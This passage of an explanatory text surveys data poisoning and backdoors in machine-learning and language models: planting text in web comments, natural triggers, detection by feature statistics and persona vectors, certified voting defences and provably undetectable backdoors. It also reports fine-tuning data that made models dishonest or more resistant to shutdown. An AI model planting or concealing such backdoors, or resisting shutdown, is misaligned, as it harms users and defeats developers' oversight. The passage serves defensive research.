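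A list of trusted websites doesn't solve the problem either, because reputable sites also publish text by strangers. Graf and colleagues multiplied three rates to get the estimate, mentioned earlier, that 0.13% of attempts to place text in comments would reach a filtered dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a recent version of Common Crawl. When they replaced those comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived the program that extracts a page's main text. Filters for form, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the remaining pages.

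Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the poison probably wasn't why most pages failed. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. The researchers tested posting only on their own copies of websites, and commercial developers may use other filters, so the real rate could be quite different.

A web crawl is so large that even 0.13% of its documents is a large number of pages. All of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training dataset whose filters the researchers used. An attacker who reached 0.13% of a web crawl would therefore affect more pages than one who controlled every Wikipedia article.

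Advertisements did not work for the attacker, although they also put strangers' text on respectable pages. A browser usually loads them separately after the page itself, so the plain version that Common Crawl saves does not include them. Whether a page's source can be trusted therefore depends on how each part of the text got there, which a dataset summary omits if it gives only the website's name.

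Graf and colleagues suggest that developers keep track of this. A program could remove comments before extracting the text, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. It could also compare versions of the same page from different crawls and flag new comments for inspection. If 3.4% of the documents in our dataset had comments, a developer could delete all 3.4 million of those documents, which would remove every poisoned comment without having to identify any. These measures wouldn't stop an attacker who publishes whole pages on a new website, where there are no comments to remove and no earlier version to compare.

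## Can poison consist of data that looks ordinary?

Most of the methods so far look for outliers, records that differ measurably from the rest. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, a study of image classifiers, questions whether poison has to differ at all. It treats a trigger as another feature of the data, like a type of background or a dog breed, and argues that nobody can tell planted features from natural ones without assuming something about the data or the attack.

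### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

The researchers took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and pasted hats onto some of the cats. The labels were unchanged and still correct. A network trained on these photos was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A filter for wrong labels would find nothing here, and a filter for odd objects would find only cats in hats, which also occur in ordinary photos.

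Their second example is the tennis ball, which has its own class in ImageNet. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network trained on the original photos label the picture "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10. The ball and the antlers work just like triggers, although nobody planted them.

Suppose a pet costume shop publishes 250 photos of cats in hats. An attacker could publish the same 250 files instead. The two datasets would be identical, so every summary of them would be too, and reading every record wouldn't reveal who published the files or why. Only information about where the files came from could distinguish the two cases.

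A developer who wants to limit the harm can often ignore this difference. If a hat makes a classifier label a dog as a cat, the classifier is faulty, whoever caused the fault.

### What the argument proves

These examples show that a detector needs assumptions, but they don't show that detection fails when those assumptions are good. The argument applies to a defender who knows nothing about how natural images are distributed, and most defenders know something. Suppose one cat in 1,000 wears a hat in a reference dataset and one in 20 does in the suspect dataset. Counting hats would reveal the difference. The chi-squared limit gives the size such an excess must reach to be detected when the tester knows the clean distribution.

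The argument and Pichler and colleagues' proof both rule out a universal detector, so every defence is open to attacks that break its assumption. Besides latent separability, a common assumption is that the trigger has a certain form, such as being small, but a hat used as a trigger need not be small.

Some defences assume that poisoned records never improve a model's accuracy on clean ones. This is reasonable when the attacker uses wrong labels, because a photo of a plane labelled "bird" doesn't help a model recognise birds. But the assumption can fail when the labels are correct, since a poisoned photo of a cat in a hat, labelled "cat", can still help the model recognise cats.

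A defender can also assume that the clean data lets a model learn its task from features that occur in more records than the attacker can alter. Under this assumption, the defender can prove that no attack of that size will work. However, much of what a model needs to learn appears in few records. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, such guarantees cover only a limited number of poisoned records if the model is to stay accurate.

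### Looking for the strongest feature

The paper's own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let *g*(*j*) be the average output of a model on inputs with a certain feature, when exactly *j* of its training records have that feature. The output measures how much the model prefers the label in the dataset to the next best one. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such record:

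*s*(*j*) = *g*(*j* + 1) − *g*(*j*).

One more photo of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while one more photo with grass in it changes very little.

The assumption is that, among features that occur in equally many records, the trigger is the strongest when the training data include a set share of the records containing each feature, such as half. This is plausible if the attack succeeds, because a model should ignore the trigger when there is no poison and respond to it when all the poison is present, so the trigger's strength must be high somewhere in between. If another feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so a defence has no reason to flag the attacker's first.

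The method then works as follows.

1. Train many networks, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. Use the results to estimate how much the presence of each training image raises or lowers the output on every other image.
3. Search for a group of images that raise one another's outputs much more than the remaining images do.
4. Repeat the search from many random starting points and for several group sizes, and score each image by how often it ends up in the group.
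5. Remove the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

If the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate, an exhaustive search in step 3 provably finds exactly the poisoned images. That search would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximate one.

Tests of the method covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 networks trained for each. The table shows how often the final network correctly classified images that contained the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 86% to 87% before any defence. Inverse Self-Paced Learning is a defence that assumes poison does not help with clean records.

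| Labels of the poisoned images | Poisoned share | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong | 5% | 13% | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Wrong | 1.5% | 50% | 78% | 86% | 84% |
| Wrong | 5% | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| Correct | 1.5% | 76% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Correct | 5% | 42% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
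| Correct | 5% | 72% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct | 10% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

The strongest-feature method was the only one that worked well against all eight attacks. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better against the first six attacks but much worse against the last.

The assumption failed at first against the attack in the second row. Networks trained on half the images had already learned the trigger so well that more poison made no difference, so the trigger's strength was almost zero. The lookup program from the purple lighthouse example behaves the same way. With three clean passages, the first poisoned one raises the probability of porridge from 0% to 25%, but the 126th raises it by only 0.02 percentage points. Training on 30% of the images instead of half solved the problem, but the researchers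 diagnosed the problem using the list of poisoned images, which a defender would not have.

The method would be hard to use on our dataset. The smallest poisoned share in the table is 6,000 times as large as ours. Training 100,000 models to check one dataset is possible with small image classifiers but not with large language models. A table of how each of 100 million documents affects every other would have 10 quadrillion entries.

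The assumption may also fail on web text. Suppose 250 documents mention the same small village, and all of them name the river that runs through it. The lookup program learns this link as strongly as the one between purple lighthouses and porridge. The web must contain many such facts, so the trigger would probably be one of many equally strong features. A developer who removed all of these features would also remove much of what the model could have learned about villages.

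### Influence spread over many records

Poison can also be hard to spot because no single record carries much of it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, collected 6,575 fine-tuning datasets that change a language model's behaviour in ways their contents don't suggest. Each contains about 150 prompts with answers. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Three language models read this dataset, and all three picked the wrong effect from a list of eight behaviours.

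In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens to teach language models secret responses to secret prompts that appeared nowhere in the training text.

Side effects can also arise by accident. Ye and colleagues mention a business-skills dataset that, by their account, made Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect discovered after the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, confirms that training focused on business skills and on withstanding hostile agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" in Opus 4.7. The system card doesn't identify a particular dataset or give the date when Anthropic discovered the effect. It also doesn't describe the training records, so an outsider can't judge whether a careful reader would have seen the problem in them.

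Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, which made the new model worse at business. In a simulation where each model ran a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992 at the highest effort setting. Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals. The training that had encouraged dishonesty had also taught something useful, so it was not simply bad data to throw out.

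When a poison's influence is spread over many records, a summary can detect it better than inspecting the records one by one. Suppose a developer scores 100,000 fine-tuning examples for flattery, and half of them have been altered to score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than normal. Someone using a single example's score to judge whether it was altered would be right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. But the average of all the scores rises by 0.05 standard deviations, which is 11 times the typical chance difference between two datasets of this size.

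This works only because so many of the records have changed. The average would not reveal 250 such documents among 100 million.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of this kind of attack varied with the percentage of poisoned records rather than their number, and that the data-level defences tested did not reliably stop it. That would make sense for an attack that instils a general attitude, because many clean records also affect the attitude and dilute the poison. If so, 250 documents in 100 million are probably too few. A larger share of poison is easier for a summary to detect, but only if the summary measures something the poison has changed.

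### Comparing datasets concept by concept

An auditor rarely knows in advance whether to measure flattery, sarcasm or something else. A *sparse autoencoder* can supply a long list of candidates. It is a small network that converts a language model's internal activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given token. After training, many features correspond to something people can recognise, such as mentions of dogs.

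In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used about 61,500 such features to compare datasets. They ran the documents through a language model and used the autoencoder to identify the features present in each document. For each feature, they subtracted the share of documents containing it in one dataset from the share in the other, then ranked the features by the difference. The result is a dataset summary with one row per feature, each labeled in plain words.

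The method worked fairly well in tests where the researchers knew the right answer. They compared film descriptions from different genres and chatbot answers in different tones, then had a language model judge how closely the top five features matched the real difference. On a scale where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related, the average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. The method also found larger differences between different chatbots' answers than a language model did when asked to describe them, at an eighth to a half of the cost.

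Jiang and colleagues highlight large differences. For instance, Grok-4's answers invited further conversation 46 percentage points more often than those of other leading models. The smallest difference among their main examples is 5 points. In our dataset, 250 poisoned documents can raise the frequency of a feature by at most 0.00025 points, which is 20,000 times smaller than that 5-point difference. If a stormy month raised the share of documents about the weather from 3.00% to 3.01%, that feature would rank far above anything the poison changed.

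Ranking features by statistical significance would help somewhat. Suppose the suspect and reference datasets are equally large and feature counts vary only by chance. If we allow a 1% chance of at least one false alarm across 61,500 features, an extra 250 documents would be significant for a feature that occurred in fewer than about 1,000 clean documents. They would easily be significant for a feature for purple lighthouses, but not for one for lighthouses in general, with 30,000 clean documents. An autoencoder with 61,500 features can't have one for every unusual pair of words, so it is more likely to have the general feature.

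### Features that occur together

Jiang and colleagues also looked for unexpected pairs of features in a single dataset, which doesn't require a reference dataset. They measured how strongly two features *a* and *b* are linked by

log[*p*(*a*,*b*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))] / (−log *p*(*a*,*b*)),

where *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are the shares of documents that contain each feature and *p*(*a*,*b*) is the share that contain both. The result is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had little to do with each other.

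To test this, the researchers planted ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. Each of the ten had an odd combination of features, such as Croatian text full of emojis or baseball rules explained in slang. The method found the planted combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed correlations found them unreliably, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. This is a reason to doubt that written descriptions of a dataset would reveal rarer poison, because the planted texts were 1% of the total, 4,000 times the share of poison in our example.

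The measure is better suited to rare poison than a difference in frequency because it depends on how much more often two features occur together than expected. But the features still have to be specific. Suppose porridge normally appears in 10,000 of the 100 million documents. A feature for purple lighthouses would score 0.71 with porridge, while a feature for all lighthouses would score only 0.34. Jiang and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.6 in one test on real data, which would miss the second pair. A lower cutoff would let through more harmless pairs from the about 1.9 billion that 61,500 features form.

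The same method also found something close to a natural backdoor. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 of the examples used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. Answers to math prompts often contained the words "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to repeat the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and featured a character, and sometimes did so for programming questions with those features. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the examples. Nobody had attacked the dataset, and each answer would have looked harmless to a reader.

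### Measuring a dataset by its effect on character

Another approach uses *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits, such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. A developer can run each training example through a model and measure how far its representation lies along one of these directions, which is called its projection. Comparing the average projection with that of a reference dataset shows whether the training data leans towards the trait. Ye and colleagues list the original work on persona vectors among the methods that could help screen data before training.

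*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found these directions in the open model OLMo-3 after just 0.22% of its pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still changed its behaviour in most cases. A developer might therefore be able to use directions from an early copy of a model to screen the rest of the training data. The study covered only four traits, though, and did not test the directions as a screen.

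A direction may also measure more than the trait it is named after. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) warns that persona vectors may overlap with a model's tendency to refuse requests. If so, a dataset with many refusals could seem to differ from another in flattery when it doesn't.

It can also miss some of the influence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied fine-tuning datasets that make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of the data. When the data consisted of bad medical advice, steering the model away from the harmful persona during training made the misbehaviour spread more. The paper suggests that the persona was only part of what the model learned from this data. It also proposes screening datasets by measuring how much the training error changes along the persona direction. But it takes this measurement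 in a model already fine-tuned on the suspect data, so a developer would need a trial run first.

Our 250 documents would barely move the average projection. Scoring documents one at a time would avoid this problem, but it could still miss a passage about porridge, which may not express any particular character trait.

### How well can people predict side effects?

Ye and colleagues also tested whether experts could predict a dataset's effect by reading it. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 21 judged eight datasets from a pool of 64, choosing from eight possible behaviours. They saw ten rows of each dataset and could open all 150 or so, which they did in about a third of cases. The typical judgment took 2.6 minutes.

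In 63% of cases, the researchers named a behaviour that the dataset caused. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because the average dataset caused about four of the eight behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, was right in 86% of cases.

These figures make the task look easier than it was. About 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 67%, slightly better than the human experts. When the language model correctly named a behaviour other than the one Ye and colleagues had selected the dataset for, it was usually this one. When they counted only the behaviour they had selected each dataset for, guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The experts showed little skill, at 21%, while the language model clearly showed some, at 57%.

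The experts did worst on the datasets where language models also did poorly. On those, the experts were only 5 percentage points better than chance, compared with 24 points on the easiest datasets.

The task was easier than a real audit in one way, because each dataset was known to have a side effect. Nobody had to decide whether a dataset was safe, so the study doesn't show how often the experts or the language model would raise a false alarm about ordinary data.

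It is also weak evidence about sparse poison, because these datasets had no rare trigger and the influence did not come from a few rows hidden among a huge number of unrelated ones. A sample can therefore be useful even for a large dataset if the influence is spread evenly, but in our example, a random sample of 150 documents would almost certainly contain no poison.

A developer could fine-tune a small model on the data and test it, instead of predicting the effect. Ye and colleagues selected datasets by their effect on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then tried them on five other models of up to 14 billion. In 72% of cases, the effect appeared in all five. For the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, this figure was 53%. Some effects failed to appear when the researchers fine-tuned the same model again, so one trial run might not be enough. The developer would also have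 to test for the right behaviour, using the right trigger if there is one.

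## Can training tolerate poison that nobody finds?

Deleting suspicious records limits the harm only if the poisoned ones look suspicious. A developer can instead keep every record and train the model so that no small group of records can change its answers.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to do this for classifiers.

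1. Use a hash function to assign each training record to one of a fixed number of parts. The assignment depends only on the record's own content, so adding one record doesn't move any others.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every model the same input and return the most common answer.

A poisoned record falls in one part of the training data and can influence only the model trained on that part. To be safe, the method assumes that a single poisoned record gives the attacker complete control of that model. This is pessimistic, but Peinemann and colleagues proved that one sample can plant a backdoor in some simple models.

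Suppose there are 101 models, of which 70 vote "cat" and 31 vote "dog". Each vote the attacker changes takes one from "cat" and gives one to "dog", so it cuts the lead of 39 by two. After 19 changes "cat" still wins by 51 to 50, and the 20th change makes "dog" the winner. In general, if the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the answer survives

(*a* − *b*)/2

added or deleted records, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Replacing a record counts as two changes, because the old record disappears from one part and the new one may appear in another.

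The guarantee also applies to a dataset that may already be poisoned. If a developer sees a vote of 70 to 31 and an attacker added no more than 19 records, the clean dataset would have produced the same answer. The developer doesn't need to find those records or know whether they exist. The answer may still be wrong, but the poison didn't change it.

A vote among models can tolerate 250 added documents only if the leading answer is ahead by about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models even if they all agree.

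The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many images can be added or deleted while the vote is still guaranteed to be correct on half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
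| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes but weaker models. This works well on MNIST, where models that are wrong half the time make different mistakes, so the vote is still right. On CIFAR-10 the votes soon become too divided. Even the best result on CIFAR-10 tolerates only nine poisoned images out of 50,000, while the attacks on it described earlier all used at least 50. The vote is also right only 70% of the time, compared with 92% to 93% for Tran and colleagues' networks.

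### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly get larger numbers by assuming a weaker attacker, or by starting from a model that has already learned from other data. (An exception is *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which strengthens the original guarantee by letting each record reach several models in a controlled way.)

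If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels need splitting. Levine and Feizi's version for this case tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 parts. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one changed label controls a model, and calculates how many it takes to control each one. For one type of very wide network, ten parts tolerated a median of 219 changed labels, and 1,000 parts only 173. The 219 is below Levine and Feizi's 392, which comes from different networks, but it takes a hundredth as many models. Both methods assume that only labels change, so neither helps against an attacker who writes whole documents.

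*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts ready-made models using both text and example images. On Tiered-ImageNet, a standard image dataset, one version had a certified accuracy of 48% at a poisoning budget of seven, while the older methods in the comparison fell to 0%.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the vote to language models. They split 50,000 examples of requests that require a software tool into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change which tool won the vote. Voting selected the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

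That is almost the number in our example, but out of 50,000 fine-tuning examples instead of 100 million documents. All 500 copies also started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could be in every copy, and they might all vote for the backdoor's output. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

They also distinguish guaranteeing that no word changes from guaranteeing that a particular harmful answer won't appear. These guarantees are nearly the same for a classifier but very different for text. Suppose 51 models choose "stir" as the next word and 50 choose "mix". One poisoned record can change the answer to "mix", which hardly matters. For "burn" to win, starting with no votes, the attacker has to take votes from both of the other words, which requires 35 poisoned records. Ruling out a particular harmful answer is therefore often much easier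 than guaranteeing that no word changes.

Guaranteeing that every word of an answer stays the same is hard. The researchers split a set of preference data (pairs of answers, with a mark showing which is better) into 20 parts. Even the best method guaranteed only about the first eight tokens of an answer when one record was poisoned, and about the first token when nine were. The vote did much better against an actual attack than its guarantee. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and at most 6% of the time against the vote.

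### How much poison is too much for any defence?

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if the most data-efficient learning method needs *m* clean samples to get a particular answer right, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of *n*/*m* poisoned samples in a training set of *n*. The attacker in this conjecture knows the clean distribution and can delete samples as well as add them.

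If *n*/*m* records are poisoned, a random group of *m* records contains one poisoned record on average, so most groups large enough to learn from contain poison.

If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. Splitting *n* records into parts of *m* and training a model on each part gives *n*/*m* models. If the right answer has a clear lead, the vote tolerates a number of poisoned records proportional to *n*/*m*. A stronger defence then requires models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues achieved this by training on altered copies of the images, which roughly doubled the tolerance on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB at similar accuracy.

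They proved matching results for three simple tasks, with some restrictions on the learning method. In the first, the learner can already sort inputs into the right groups and only has to learn each group's name. In the second, it has to memorise unrelated facts. In the third, it has to tell apart classes whose records follow bell curves around different centres. In the memorising task, if 100 million records cover a million facts equally, each fact appears about 100 times. A learner then needs on the order of a million records to have a good chance of seeing a given fact, but an attacker only has to change on the order of 100 to corrupt it.

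For noisy tasks, the conjecture seems too pessimistic. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the learner has to say which side is more likely. Getting this right with 98% confidence takes about 10,000 clean tosses. With a million tosses, *n*/*m* is 100, but heads would lead by about 20,000, so a learner that picks the majority side would tolerate nearly 20,000 added tails.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) similarly object that the conjecture can overestimate attackers who only add records and want to raise the overall error, and that *m* is usually unknown. They found that the same attacks, with 3% poison, raised a linear classifier's error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of digits and by more than 30 on a set of emails.

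Two theorems give firmer limits on the error caused by an attacker who knows the test question in advance. Both depend on ε, the poisoned fraction of the training data, and the *VC dimension d*, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible combination. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best achievable error is of order *d*ε if some model in the class fits the clean data perfectly. For noisy data, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the extra error is of order √(*d*ε), up to logarithmic factors, and only if the learner makes some random choices. With *d* = 1,000 and 250 poisoned documents in 100 million, the formulas give 0.25% and 5%, ignoring constants. A network with billions of parameters probably has a VC dimension in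 the billions too, which would put both results above 100%.

### Why the same 250 documents still work

The conjecture seems to conflict with the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If *m* stays the same, the number of poisoned records that a defence can tolerate should grow with the dataset, but about 250 documents were enough to poison the model at every size they tried.

These results are consistent because *n*/*m* describes the best possible defence, whereas Souly and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way, which exposes a single model to all the poison. Suppose a developer instead split the dataset into parts of 200,000 documents and trained one model on each. A dataset of 100 million documents would give 500 models, and a unanimous vote would tolerate 250 poisoned documents. A dataset of 10 billion would give 50,000 models and tolerate 25,000. The extra data helps only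 because the developer uses it to train more voting models.

Because a backdoor needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, voting may be more useful than its guarantee suggests. Five unanimous models are guaranteed to tolerate only two poisoned documents. But if 250 documents fall evenly into five parts, each model trains on about 50, and in the gibberish experiment even 100 were too few to create the backdoor at any model size. An attacker who knew the hash function could direct the documents to three of the five parts, but would still need enough in each to backdoor its model. This extrapolates from one kind of backdoor, and a different attack might need fewer documents per model.

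### When the trigger never occurs in clean data

The number *m* belongs to a particular question, and for a question that contains the trigger it can mean very different things.

Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water and also mentions a purple lighthouse. The phrase doesn't affect the right answer, so *m* is the amount of data a model needs to learn about boiling water and to ignore irrelevant remarks. *m* can be small even if no clean document mentions a purple lighthouse. The clean models answer the question, and they outvote the few that write about porridge.

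Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that voting protects against backdoors only if the trigger doesn't also mislead clean models. The tennis balls and antlers described earlier don't meet this condition because they fool unpoisoned networks.

For images, a developer can partly replace this condition with a proof. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines voting with random noise added to the test image. If poison has reached *R* of *N* models, a randomly chosen model is clean with probability 1 − *R*/*N*, and the noise limits how much a small trigger can change a clean model's answer. The paper demonstrates these joint guarantees on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They cover only triggers that change the image slightly, and it isn't obvious whether adding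 two words to a sentence would count as a slight change.

If the user asks about the purple lighthouse itself, only three clean documents in 100 million are relevant, so a learner has to read about 33 million documents to expect to see one, and *m* is about 33 million. That makes *n*/*m* about three, so no defence can tolerate more than a few poisoned documents. The lookup program from earlier chapters fits this limit, since four poisoned passages were enough to outnumber the three clean ones. If no clean document mentions the lighthouse, *m* is infinite, because the answer can't be learned from clean data. The best possible output is then "I don't know".

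### Why voting does not suit one large language model

To guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents in our dataset, a developer would need to split it into at least 500 parts of 200 million tokens each. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, each part would be enough to train a model with 10 million parameters, a sixtieth the size of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained. The whole dataset would be enough to train a single model with 5 billion parameters.

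Five hundred tiny models would take little compute to train, but they would be very poor at language, and combining their votes wouldn't fix that. Quality already fell quickly on CIFAR-10. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that splitting a graph dataset into 100 parts cut accuracy to just over 20%. Letting the models also learn from unlabelled data brought it back to between 70% and 80%, but web text has no labels, so a developer has no separate, harmless part of it to share among all the models.

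In Ghitu and Wicker's experiment, running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Larger models would take longer. Running the models in parallel avoids the delay but requires the same amount of computation. Wang and Feizi reduced the computation by making each network narrower. Sixteen narrow image classifiers took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide classifier, but still took about six to eight times as long to classify images.

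Voting on text is difficult because good models can word the same answer differently. If they vote on whole sentences, hardly any two may match, but voting on each token makes every model wait for the others before continuing.

Voting also suppresses rare knowledge. In the earlier example of 250 documents that name a village's river, a hash function spreads the documents over about 197 of the 500 parts, so about 303 models are trained on none of them. Most of the rest are trained on only one, which may not be enough to learn the river's name. The correct name could still win the vote if the models that hadn't learned it all gave different answers, but not if they gave the same better-known river nearby. Voting treats 250 documents about a purple lighthouse the same way.

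A developer could get more protection from each part by hashing the website's name instead of the document. All pages from one site would then go to one model, and the guarantee would be measured in poisoned websites instead of poisoned documents. That would help against someone who posts 250 comments on one platform, but not against someone with 250 sites. A very large platform might also fill a part by itself.

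### Checking the finished model

Developers can also examine a model before releasing it, whatever training method they use. Ordinary tests are a weak check because backdoored models do about as well on them as clean ones.

An auditor could instead try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences. At 1,000 tests a second, trying each once would take about 116 days, and trying every three-token sequence would take more than 30,000 years. For longer triggers, the auditor needs a shortlist, such as the phrases that stand out in a comparison of phrase counts.

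Some backdoors are undetectable by any practical audit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. They prove that a dishonest company can keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

The first construction works for any classifier. Without the key, an auditor who can only query the model and has realistic computing power can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so testing won't reveal the backdoor. In the second construction, the auditor can examine all the model's parameters and its training data, and still can't efficiently tell whether there is a backdoor. The proof for this construction covers two simple kinds of model, including a neural network with one hidden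 layer. Both results depend on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

In the second construction, the training data are clean. The company runs the agreed training method on them and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, so neither summarizing the dataset nor reading every record could reveal the tampering.

However, the proof concerns a malicious trainer. Someone who only publishes web pages doesn't choose the random numbers or write the model's code, so the proof doesn't show that such a person could plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable because of spectral signatures. They didn't prove this, and Qi and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 got past spectral signatures in the same year.

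A client who distrusts the trainer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them correctly, though such proofs take much more computation than the training itself. Further training on clean data weakened some of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but it may not help here, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their first kind of backdoor can survive it.
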